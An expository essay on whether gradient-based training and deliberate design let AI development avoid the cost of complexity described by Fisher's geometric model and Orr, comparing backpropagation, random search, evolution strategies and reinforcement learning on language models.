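# Whether gradient training and deliberate design escape evolution's cost of complexity

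## The cost of complexity in evolution and the argument drawn from it

The cost of complexity is the slowdown in improvement as a system gains traits or parts that a single change can disturb. The idea comes from population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread through populations. The geneticist H. Allen Orr named it in his 2000 paper *Adaptation and the cost of complexity*, whose mathematics implies that complex organisms adapt more slowly than simple ones.

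A similar claim appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, those design better ones still, and progress speeds up. Sceptics reply that the systems will also become more complicated, which will slow progress. Others answer that AI developers do not work the way evolution does, so they need not face its cost of complexity. Judging between these views requires knowing what that cost consists of.

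### Mutation, selection and pleiotropy

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA. It is random in the sense that nothing steers it towards what the organism needs. A mutation that helps its carriers leave more offspring tends to become more common over the generations, which biologists call natural selection. Evolution is in this sense a blind search for higher fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave.

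Blind search becomes harder when one change does several things at once. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is common. *Regulatory networks may evolve to favor adaptive foresight* (Couce, 2024) reports that genes for transcription factors, the proteins that turn other genes up or down, make up about 10% of the genome of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The median transcription factor regulates seven genes, and nearly 18% regulate more than 20. A mutation in a transcription factor gene may improve one trait and harm several others.

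The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher compared the situation to a microscope slightly out of focus. Randomly turning one knob may well sharpen the image, but randomly turning fifty at once will probably blur it.

### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher expressed the same idea geometrically in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). He represented an organism as a point in a space with n axes, one for each trait. The organism sits at a distance z from the optimum, the point with the best possible combination of traits. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

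*The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014) defines complexity, n, as the number of independent traits that an organism exposes to selection. The standard model assumes universal pleiotropy, meaning that every mutation affects every trait.

In three dimensions, the better positions fill a sphere with the optimum at its centre and the organism on its surface. The surface is almost flat over the length of a very short step, so about half of all directions lead inside. Fewer directions lead inside when the step is longer, and none do when it is longer than the sphere's diameter. Adding traits has a similar effect to lengthening the step. In a space of many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction of the optimum, so a random step is mostly sideways, and moving sideways takes the organism farther from the optimum.

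For more than about ten traits, the chance that a mutation helps is approximately

1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n / 2z

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take a mutation of size r = 0.1 and an organism at distance z = 1. With n = 100 traits, x is 0.5 and the mutation helps about 31% of the time. With n = 10,000 traits, x is 5 and the chance drops to about 3 in 10 million.

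The distance z matters too. At n = 100, an organism that has already covered half the distance to the optimum has only a 16% chance of gaining from the same mutation. Experiments on viruses that infect bacteria show a similar pattern. Tenaillon reports that as many as 20% of mutations helped in extremely unfit strains, while researchers detected no helpful ones in very fit strains. A blind search can therefore slow down for two separate reasons, because it has more traits to keep in order or because it has less left to gain. Both have counterparts in AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise distinguishes a process that runs out of room for improvement from one that is slowed by its own growing size or complexity. If AI progress slowed, researchers would have to work out which of the two was responsible.

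### Why smaller mutations do not remove the cost

Under this formula, smaller mutations seem to avoid the problem. If the mutation size r shrinks enough to offset the growth in n, x stays the same, and so does the chance of a helpful mutation. At n = 10,000, cutting r from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the chance back to 31%. Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds mostly by very small steps.

But a small step gains little, and it may not last. Even a helpful mutation starts in a single individual, which may die or leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. Biologists call such chance effects genetic drift. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s survives drift with a probability of only about 2s, so a 1% advantage gives it roughly a 2% chance. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that drift therefore removes most of the small helpful mutations that Fisher relied on.

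Orr combined this with Fisher's geometry. *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes for a reading group at Ghent University, goes through the derivation. The speed at which a population approaches its optimum is the product of three things: the chance that a mutation helps, the chance that a helpful mutation survives drift and spreads to the whole population, and the distance that a mutation of this kind covers. With time counted in mutations, the result is

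speed ≈ (2r²/n) × M(x) × z

where M(x) is a quantity that shrinks as x grows. For mutations of a given size, the factor 1/n alone makes the speed fall in proportion to the number of traits. M(x) falls as well, because x contains √n. Orr's result is therefore that the rate of adaptation declines at least as fast as 1/n. Tenaillon calls this a triple cost of complexity, since each of the three factors gets worse as traits multiply.

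Applied to the example, with z = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Traits (n) | Mutation size (r) | Chance that a mutation helps | Speed, with the first row as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 31% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 6% | about 1/110 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 in 10 million | about one billionth |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 31% | 1/10,000 |

In the last row, smaller mutations do far better than large ones at n = 10,000, but the population still adapts ten thousand times more slowly than the one with 100 traits. Only about r/√n of a typical step points towards the optimum, so each gain is a hundred times smaller and therefore a hundred times less likely to survive drift. Choosing a different mutation size does not avoid this slowdown, because the best size always corresponds to an x of about 0.95. The best r therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the best possible speed in proportion to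 1/n², so doubling the number of traits cuts that speed to a quarter.

There is some evidence of such a cost in nature. Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, estimated rates of adaptation from the genomes of wild yeast, fruit flies and house mice, and found a higher rate in yeast than in the two animals. But the sample is small, and the three species differ in much besides complexity. Modular pleiotropy, in which a mutation mostly affects a group of related traits, also reduces the cost in real organisms. Within each genome, Yıldırım and James found the fastest adaptation in genes under intermediate constraint, whereas if the cost rose steadily with constraint, the least constrained genes would adapt fastest.

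### From organisms to AI

The argument that AI will meet the same brake rarely appears in full. Reconstructed as a chain of premises, it runs:

1. When improvement comes from blind search and each change disturbs many traits, improvement slows as the number of traits grows.
2. As AI systems become more capable, they gain traits or parts that a single change can disturb.
3. Developers, whether human or artificial, improve AI largely by blind search. They cannot predict everything that a change will do, so they try changes and keep those that score better.
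4. Nothing else, such as more computing power or more intelligent developers, grows fast enough to make up for the loss.
5. Therefore AI improves more slowly as it becomes more capable, and an intelligence explosion fades out or never starts.

Orr's mathematics supports the opening premise, given universal pleiotropy and a single fixed optimum. Most of the dispute concerns the claim that developers search blindly. Engineers have purposes, unlike mutations, but having a purpose doesn't mean knowing which change will serve it. The sceptical essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* asks what evidence there is that intelligent, goal-directed experiment has an enormous advantage over evolutionary discovery after accounting for its cost. The question is fair, and the answer may differ between methods of improving AI.

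Even if developers did search blindly, Orr's numbers would not apply unchanged. An engineer can keep every helpful change they find, whereas drift removes most small helpful mutations. Without drift, the population in the last row of the table would be a hundred times slower than the one in the first row, not ten thousand times slower as in Orr's formula. A hundredfold slowdown is still large, and this figure assumes that the engineer's test can detect tiny improvements. A noisy test would bring back something much like drift.

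The best-known related argument concerns scientific understanding rather than mutation. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They observed that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought nobody could write the software for superhuman AI without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that the brake would slow progress towards that understanding.

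Allen and Greaves describe a slowdown in understanding, while Orr describes one in trial and error. The two could be connected, because developers who understand a system less well have to rely more on trying things out. But Allen and Greaves's article is weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that the article gives too little support for its claims about the pace of progress for a reader to evaluate them. Part of their case is also weaker now, because developers have since built very capable AI by training large networks on data, without the detailed account of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. It remains unclear whether research on the networks themselves faces a similar slowdown.

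### What "complexity" means for an AI system

In Orr's model, complexity is a single number, n. For an AI system, "complexity" can mean at least four things, and an argument that switches between these meanings will be flawed.

The complexity of an AI system may mean its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model produces from a given input. Large language models have many billions of them. It may also mean the number of coupled parts, where changing one part forces or spoils something in another. Two systems with equally many parts can differ greatly in how coupled they are. Neurons that serve several purposes at once are a close analogue of pleiotropic genes. A third meaning is the number of tasks the system serves. A model that translates, writes programs and answers medical questions has to stay good at all of these when its developers change it. Finally,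 complexity may mean the number of lines of code in the software that prepares the data, runs the training and connects the model to its users.

Tasks are the closest match to Fisher's traits, since a system is scored on both. Parameters are more like the positions in DNA where mutations can occur. Fisher's formula has no term for genome length, so a model with ten times as many parameters does not automatically have ten times the n, the number of traits. Coupling corresponds to pleiotropy, which is what makes adaptation harder as n grows. Lines of code measure size, and a long program made of independent pieces may be easier to change than a short one whose parts depend on each other.

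Kurzweil drew a similar distinction in his reply to Allen, which the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints in part. He argued that the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, but the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. Whether or not this is right about the brain, it illustrates why the number of parts can be a poor measure of complexity.

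### Loss, gradients and the proposed escapes

Training an AI model also requires a score, called the loss, which measures how badly the model does. For a language model, the loss might reflect how little probability the model gave to the word that came next in a text. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. If raising one parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, its slope is 2, and lowering it slightly will reduce the loss.

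*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) expresses natural selection and gradient training in one mathematical form, which combines a force pointing towards better performance with a term that rescales distances. The shared form does not determine how hard it is to find the direction of that force.

People who doubt that AI will meet evolution's brake have proposed five ways around it:

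- Gradients would give developers a direction of improvement for every parameter at once, so that they need not look for one by random trials.
- Foresight, the ability to predict what a change will do before paying to try it, would let developers discard most bad changes in advance.
- Refactoring, which means restructuring a system without changing what it does, would loosen the coupling between parts and make later changes easier.
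- Retraining from scratch, with a new model that starts from random parameters, would leave behind the entanglements that an old model had built up.
- Non-local jumps would take developers straight to designs that no series of small improving steps would have reached.

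## Gradients across all parameters at once

Gradients are the most widely used of the five proposed escapes, since developers train nearly all large AI models with them. How much they help depends on the computation needed for each gradient and on how badly blind search would do on the same problem.

### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter in one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. A more obvious method is to nudge one parameter at a time and rerun the model to see how the loss changes, but a model with a billion parameters would then need about a billion runs to produce one gradient.

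A toy model with two parameters, a and b, is enough to show how. It multiplies its input by a, multiplies the result by b, and outputs the answer. The loss is the squared difference between the output and a target. With an input of 2, a = 3, b = 0.5 and a target of 1, the forward pass gives 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 × 0.5 = 3. The output is 2 too high, so the loss is 4. The backward pass starts from the loss:

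1. The slope of a squared error is twice the error, so the slope for the output is 4.
2. The output is 6 times b, so the slope for b is 4 × 6 = 24.
3. The output is also half of the intermediate value, so the slope for the intermediate value is 4 × 0.5 = 2.
4. The intermediate value is 2 times a, so the slope for a is 2 × 2 = 4.

Each step of the backward pass reuses a slope computed in an earlier step, along with values saved from the forward pass. Adding parameters increases the arithmetic in each pass but not the number of passes.

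In a real network, most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. For a table with a million weights, the forward pass takes about a million multiplications. The backward pass takes about two million, one million to carry the slopes back to the previous layer and another million to find the slopes of the weights. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines give this count in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article about more efficient ways to adapt models. Training on an example therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, whatever the model's size.

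The gradient also accounts for some of the side effects that make pleiotropy harmful. One parameter in a language model can affect its answers on many subjects. The slope for that parameter adds up the good and bad effects of changing it on all the training examples in use, so a small step along the gradient already weighs them against each other. The slope does not include effects that the loss does not measure.

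Backpropagation requires the loss to change smoothly with the parameters and the computer to store intermediate values. Because loss surfaces curve, the slope it computes is accurate only near the current point, and a step that is too long can overshoot and make the model worse.

### Why random search slows down on a round bowl

Blind search gets far less information from each run than gradient training does. It changes the parameters at random, runs the model and gets back one number, the new loss, which isn't enough to tell which of the changes helped.

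The price of working this way is easiest to calculate on a round bowl, a surface where the loss curves upward equally in all N directions, one for each parameter. Let g be the steepness of the bowl at the current point, and let λ be its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as one moves. A trial adds an independent random number of typical size σ to every parameter. The loss then changes by about

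σgu + ½λσ²N

where u is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The first term comes from the part of the step that lies along the gradient, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it. The second term comes from the curvature. It always raises the loss, and it grows with N because a step in each direction adds a little.

A search that keeps a change only when the loss falls will discard roughly the uphill half of its trials. From the first term, it gains about 0.4σg per trial on average. The second term applies to the half that it keeps, and costs about ¼λσ²N on average. Larger steps increase both the gain and the cost, and the best compromise is a σ proportional to 1/N. The average improvement per trial is then about

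g² / 2πλN

A gradient step moves straight downhill and lowers the loss by roughly g²/λ, which does not depend on the number of parameters, N. Random search is therefore slower by a factor of about 2πN, so doubling the number of parameters doubles the number of trials it needs. The same slowdown appears in Orr's model when an engineer keeps every helpful change, which removes the effect of drift.

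For a million parameters, the formula gives about 6.3 million trials per gradient step. The factor of 2π is approximate, and an exact calculation for the round bowl gives about 4.9 million. Either figure would make blind search hopeless for a large network.

### Uneven surfaces and the effective rank

Neural networks do not have loss surfaces like round bowls. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extended the calculation to bowls that curve more in some directions than in others. For random search, the sum of the curvatures in all directions replaces λN. For gradient descent, which means taking repeated steps down the gradient, the largest curvature sets the limit, because a long step overshoots first in the steepest direction. The ratio between the two speeds becomes

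slowdown ≈ 2π × (sum of the curvatures / largest curvature)

The fraction in brackets is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter. On a round bowl it equals N. It can be very small when a few directions curve steeply and the rest are almost flat, because sideways movement along a flat direction does very little harm.

Researchers who have measured the curvatures of neural networks find this uneven pattern. Most curvatures are close to zero and a few are large. The k-th largest is roughly proportional to k^−a, where a is usually between 0.8 and 1.3. When a = 1, the second-steepest direction curves half as much as the steepest, and the thousandth curves a thousandth as much. Whitelam's formula then gives these values:

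| Exponent a | Effective rank, 1 million parameters | Slowdown, 1 million parameters | Slowdown, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (round bowl) | 1,000,000 | about 6.3 million | about 6.3 billion |
| 0.8 | 75 | about 470 | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 14 | about 90 | about 130 |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | about 24 | about 25 |

When a is greater than 1, the slowdown levels off as the network gains parameters. At a = 0.8 it keeps growing, but a thousand times as many parameters make it only about four times as large. In Whitelam's simulations on round bowls and on bowls with a = 1.3, the measured slowdown followed the formula as N grew by a factor of 100,000.

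Whitelam also showed why random trials lead in the right direction. The sideways part of a mutation is as likely to go one way as the opposite way. When mutations are small, this part barely affects whether a mutation passes selection, so it cancels out on average and the downhill part remains. Keeping the best of several small mutations therefore follows the gradient with random noise added. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) had already derived this for a single network that tries one mutation at a time. Trying a thousand mutants per generation gives less than ten times the progress of trying one, but takes a thousand times the computation.

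The slowdown formula depends on strong assumptions, and Whitelam presents it as a scaling argument rather than a proof. It assumes that the curvature is fixed and positive in every direction, whereas real networks also have directions that curve downward. It also requires small mutations. When Whitelam trained a 241-parameter network by random mutation, the average of 480 runs matched gradient descent only until the slope became too small compared with the size of the mutations.

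The formula is also limited because it compares progress per step from the same point, not the time each method takes to finish. Plain gradient descent is slow on an uneven surface because the steepest direction limits its step size, so it makes little progress along the flat ones. Developers usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which reduces this problem by adjusting the step size for each parameter separately. The gap between blind search and the best gradient methods is therefore probably wider than the table suggests, even though a gradient step takes three times as much computation as a trial.

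Grimmer (2026) objects in *Direct From Darwin* that the 2020 paper's result is useless to biologists because its acceptance rule comes from statistical physics, not population genetics. But Grimmer also argues that the mathematics of evolution already uses gradients. In an equation by the geneticist Russell Lande, the change in a population's average traits equals the population's genetic variation multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of average fitness.

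### Evolution strategies on large language models

Idealised bowls alone are weak evidence, but several groups have now run this kind of search on language models with billions of parameters. They used evolution strategies, a method that needs no backpropagation. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy and moves the model towards the alterations that scored well. In the simplest version, the update is the average of the random alterations, each weighted by its score.

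The update is a very noisy estimate of the gradient. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proved that on a surface without curvature, the estimate's squared error, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is approximately the number of parameters divided by the number of random directions. In a test on blocks of 256 weights from a small language model, estimates using 8,192 directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation, where 1 means the same direction. But the same formula implies that with 30 directions in a model of 7 billion parameters, the squared error would be more than 200 million times the squared length of the gradient, so nearly all of the step would be perpendicular to the true gradient.

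A population of 30 nevertheless turned out to be enough for Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They fine-tuned seven language models, which means they trained existing models further for a particular purpose. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that do use backpropagation, and allowed every method the same number of training evaluations. These are the percentages of problems solved by four of the models:

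| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (best) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Earlier researchers used populations of 10,000 or more on models with a few million parameters at most. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population of 30 may suffice because pretrained language models have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that adjusting them along fairly few directions is enough to adapt them. They leave the explanation to future work, but it fits well with Whitelam's, since a step that is almost entirely sideways does little damage if nearly all the sideways directions are flat.

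*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes much larger populations practical. It builds each random alteration from two thin tables of numbers instead of one full-size table, so that a graphics chip can test many altered copies of a model at once. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. EGGROLL also improved a model with 14 billion parameters from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. On HMMT, another competition, the model improved only from 11% to 13%.

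EGGROLL's lead over GRPO is partly due to the choice of model. Most of these experiments used RWKV, a type of language model that suits large populations because each copy needs little memory. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned transformers, which are more common, the two methods performed about equally well.

They also used EGGROLL for pretraining, in which a language model starts from random parameters and learns to predict text. This took much more computation. Their small model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, better than the 3.58 of a transformer trained with plain gradient descent, but it needed a population of 1,048,576 and about 180 times as many chip-hours. The two models also differed in design, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the training method. A population of two did far worse than larger ones, which suggests that many more directions matter when a model is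 trained from scratch.

Kaya and Hashemi then improved EGGROLL by testing each random direction once instead of twice and comparing its result with those of the rest of the population. With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 44.7% for the original method in about the same time, roughly 29 hours. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they report 79.1% for a model of that size, up from 71.2% with the original. Both results compare two forms of random search, so they don't show how either would do against gradient training.

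Their experiments also confirm that mutations must be small. Making the mutations four times larger cut the average reward of models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters by 70% to 100%. This drop is expected because the curvature term σ²N grows with the square of the mutation size. In a related result, Sarkar and colleagues proved that the average update approaches the true gradient only if the mutation size shrinks faster than 1/√N as the model grows, and that with larger mutations the update can diverge even on smooth surfaces.

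### How much of the escape comes from the gradient

The number of parameters alone cannot show that AI will meet evolution's cost of complexity. Backpropagation removes the factor of N entirely, and even a blind search would not be slowed by the full factor on the surfaces that neural networks seem to have. A blind search would slow down if the effective rank rose, so effective rank is a better candidate than the number of parameters for the n in Fisher's model.

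The shape of the surface accounts for more of the escape than the gradient does. With a million parameters and a = 1, going from a round bowl to the uneven surface cuts the slowdown of blind search from 6.3 million to 90, a factor of about 70,000. Switching from blind search to gradient descent then removes the remaining factor of 90, which is still a very large saving when a training run costs millions of dollars. But developers did not plan the shape of the surface, and they could lose its benefit if a future design had a less favourable one.

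The gradient also helps with only part of what developers do. It gives the slope of the loss for each parameter of a fixed design, provided the loss is smooth, which is not always the case. It gives no slope for the number of layers, the choice of training data or the training code, so developers must compare alternatives for these by experiment or prediction.

### When the gradient has to come from trials

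In reinforcement learning, a model improves through rewards for what it does. A language model might write a long solution to a mathematics problem and receive a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This reward is sparse because the model receives only one number after writing thousands of tokens (words or word fragments). Backpropagation also cannot compute the gradient of the reward directly, because the model picks each token from a fixed list, partly at random, and a small change in a parameter does not smoothly turn a wrong answer into a right one.

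Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, get around this by changing the probabilities of the answers. GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A checker scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. The result is the answer's advantage, which is positive for answers that did better than average.
3. Backpropagation finds how to change every parameter so as to make each answer more likely.
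4. The update adds up these directions, each multiplied by the advantage of its answer.

In reinforcement learning, backpropagation still computes exact gradients, but only for the probabilities of answers the model happened to try. The algorithm can determine only by trial which of those answers should become more likely. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* accordingly classes PPO and GRPO as searches among different answers from one model, unlike methods that search among altered copies of the model.

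Estimates from a few trials are noisy, and they get worse as success becomes rarer. In the simplest case, one parameter controls the odds of a correct answer, which the model gives with probability p. If the algorithm uses the raw rewards, it needs about (1 − p)/p trials to reduce the noise in the estimated slope to the size of the slope. It needs one trial at a success rate of 50%, 99 at 1% and almost 10,000 at 0.01%. Subtracting the average reward helps a lot at 50% but hardly at all at 1%, because nearly all the information comes from the rare successes.

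Long answers add a different kind of noise. The reward applies to the whole answer, so every token in a successful solution becomes more likely, including those that made no difference or were mistakes. Each extra token adds another random choice for the algorithm to average out. Qiu and colleagues think this is why evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO on Countdown. An evolution strategy draws its random numbers once per copy of the model, and Qiu and colleagues turned off the randomness in choosing tokens. They also cite a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the work of searching among parameters grows with the square of their number, while the work of searching among actions grows with the fourth power of the task's length. By that analysis, searching among parameters could take less work on a long enough task, even with billions of them.

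The smallest model in the table solved 0.1% of the Countdown problems before training, so PPO and GRPO had almost no successes to reinforce and left it at 0.5% or below. Randomly changing the parameters raised it to 14.4%. For this model, trying altered copies helped more than knowing the exact slopes for every answer. But Countdown is only one task, and EGGROLL matched GRPO on transformers, which suggests that such large gaps are not typical.

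### Bits per episode

We can also see the problem by counting the information that training receives. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Thinking Machines argue that a policy gradient method can get only about one bit of information from each episode (one complete attempt at a task). The update is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so any information about what counts as correct must come through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, regardless of model size or answer length.

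In one experiment, Schulman and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems, with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. They therefore expected that a small add-on with 3 million adjustable parameters could absorb all of this information, and training the add-on did match training the full model. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million episodes, which by the same count supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

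*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but much of a text is predictable, so Ord estimates that a model can learn up to about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward learns less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a human more than an hour, Ord thinks a million tokens per attempt is plausible, which would lower the figure by another factor of 100. Overall, reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation.

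A pass-or-fail reward also provides at most one bit per episode, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, an episode provides about 0.08 bits on average. A model that always fails learns nothing, just as a population without helpful mutations does not adapt.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and it may learn less. Ord lists several reasons for caution. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether a solution worked but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

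The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) takes this last point further. Its author had agreed with Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with the strong gains that reinforcement learning can bring in as few as ten update steps. Counting bits also predicts that a model should learn faster by imitating its own successful answers than by reinforcement learning, since imitation provides a signal at every token, but according to the essay it learns more slowly. The essay proposes that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to the task and acts as noise, whereas the few bits from a reward all concern success. The author calls this speculative and gives no new measurements, but it would explain why so little information can change a model so much.

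The essay does not dispute that the bits are few, and it concludes that reinforcement learning can move a model a short distance very precisely but could not teach it language from scratch. Earlier systems that learned video games from rewards alone needed millions of hours of play. Developers of language models avoid this by first training on data that resembles the target task, until the model succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. Most of the learning therefore comes from the rich gradients of pretraining, before trial and error begins.

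Sparse rewards therefore make training more like blind search. The bit limit does not depend on the number of parameters, so the factor of N from the round bowl does not return. Instead, learning slows as tasks get longer and success gets rarer. Both tend to happen as developers ask more of their models, so this cost of complexity comes from harder tasks, not larger networks.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation in practice. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to show that letting a model use 100 times as much computation when answering improved performance about as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the research group Epoch AI, disputes how far this result extends. It points out that the data are thin and that reinforcement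 learning has probably become much more efficient since those models came out. It adds that reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks that no amount of extra computation when answering would have solved.

Developers can also change the feedback. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes research agents that work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes and leave detailed records of their reasoning, tool use and errors. Standard training reduces all this to one number. An evaluator who has worked out where an attempt went wrong could write down the reason with little extra effort, and a training method that used the explanation would not be limited to one bit per episode. Its progress would then depend on how often the evaluator correctly identifies the mistake, which is likely to become harder as tasks get longer.

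## Whether larger networks are harder to improve

If parameters behave like Fisher's traits, the cost of complexity implies that a random change should help a large neural network less often than a small one. The low effective rank of real loss surfaces is a reason to doubt this, but the evidence is indirect. A more direct test is to make random changes to models of different sizes and count how many help.

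### How often a random change helps

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ran this test on language models that had already gone through pretraining. They call the share of random changes that help the solution density. For a model with parameters θ and a test score s, it is

δ(m) = the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

where ε is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, and m is the smallest improvement that counts. With m = 0, a change counts if the altered model does at least as well as the original.

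Gan and Isola tested 500 altered copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They drew the random numbers, which had a typical size of 0.005, from the same bell curve for every model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. The share also rose with model size when they counted only copies that improved by more than a certain margin, such as 5%.

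Fisher's model predicts the reverse if every parameter counts as a trait. The largest model has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the number of traits, n, would be 64 times as large, and noise of the same size per parameter moves the model eight times as far. At the same distance from the optimum, x = r√n / 2z would therefore be 64 times as large, and helpful changes would almost disappear. Larger models also start with higher scores on these tests, so they have less to gain, which should have made helpful changes rarer still.

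The rise is less dramatic than it looks, because a change that moved the score up or down at random would match or beat the original about half the time. A figure of 64% therefore mostly means that noise of this size does a large model little harm. The same noise may be too strong for a small model. In other experiments, Gan and Isola could improve even the smallest model using noise of 0.001 to 0.003.

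Having many parameters is also not enough. When Gan and Isola searched around untrained models, the scores stayed near zero at every size. To find out why, they studied a much simpler network that learned to continue curves. When this network had been trained on several kinds of curve, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, random changes to it produced many different continuations, and some fitted a new curve very well. Random changes to an untrained network produced no good continuations. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so it had little to gain. Varied training therefore seems to matter, but Gan and Isola leave open why it has this effect in language models.

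### Changes that help one task and hurt others

Gan and Isola also found something that resembles pleiotropy. They scored 500 altered copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, then measured how much the copies' rankings differed between tasks. Their measure, 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings, is 0 when the copies rank in the same order on every task and about 1 when the rankings are unrelated. It rose steadily with model size, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others.

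This is a problem for a developer who wants one model to be good at everything. Suppose a random change has a 60% chance of leaving performance on any given task no worse, and the tasks are unrelated. Only about 3% of changes would then leave performance on all seven tasks no worse, and with 20 tasks only about 1 in 27,000 would. Blind search would therefore face a cost of complexity after all, but it would depend on the number of tasks rather than the number of parameters.

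The cost of complexity is probably smaller in practice than in this example, because skills overlap. Some of the measured disagreement may also be noise. If most changes barely affect a large model, chance differences in scoring will determine how the copies rank, and the rankings for different tasks will look unrelated even if no copy is a specialist.

### Random guessing with a vote

Gan and Isola turned their findings into a training method called RandOpt, which uses no gradients and no sequence of steps:

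1. Make 5,000 copies of a model and add random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Score every copy on 200 training problems.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Give each new problem to all 50 copies and take the most common answer.

They compared RandOpt with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, allowing each method the same amount of computation for training. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

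| Model and task | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordering the sentences of a story | 46.7 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 60.2 | 48.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.7 |

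In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model scored 0.5% or below on Countdown when trained with PPO or GRPO. In the first row, both methods did about as well as evolution strategies, so their earlier disadvantage probably depended on the training settings.

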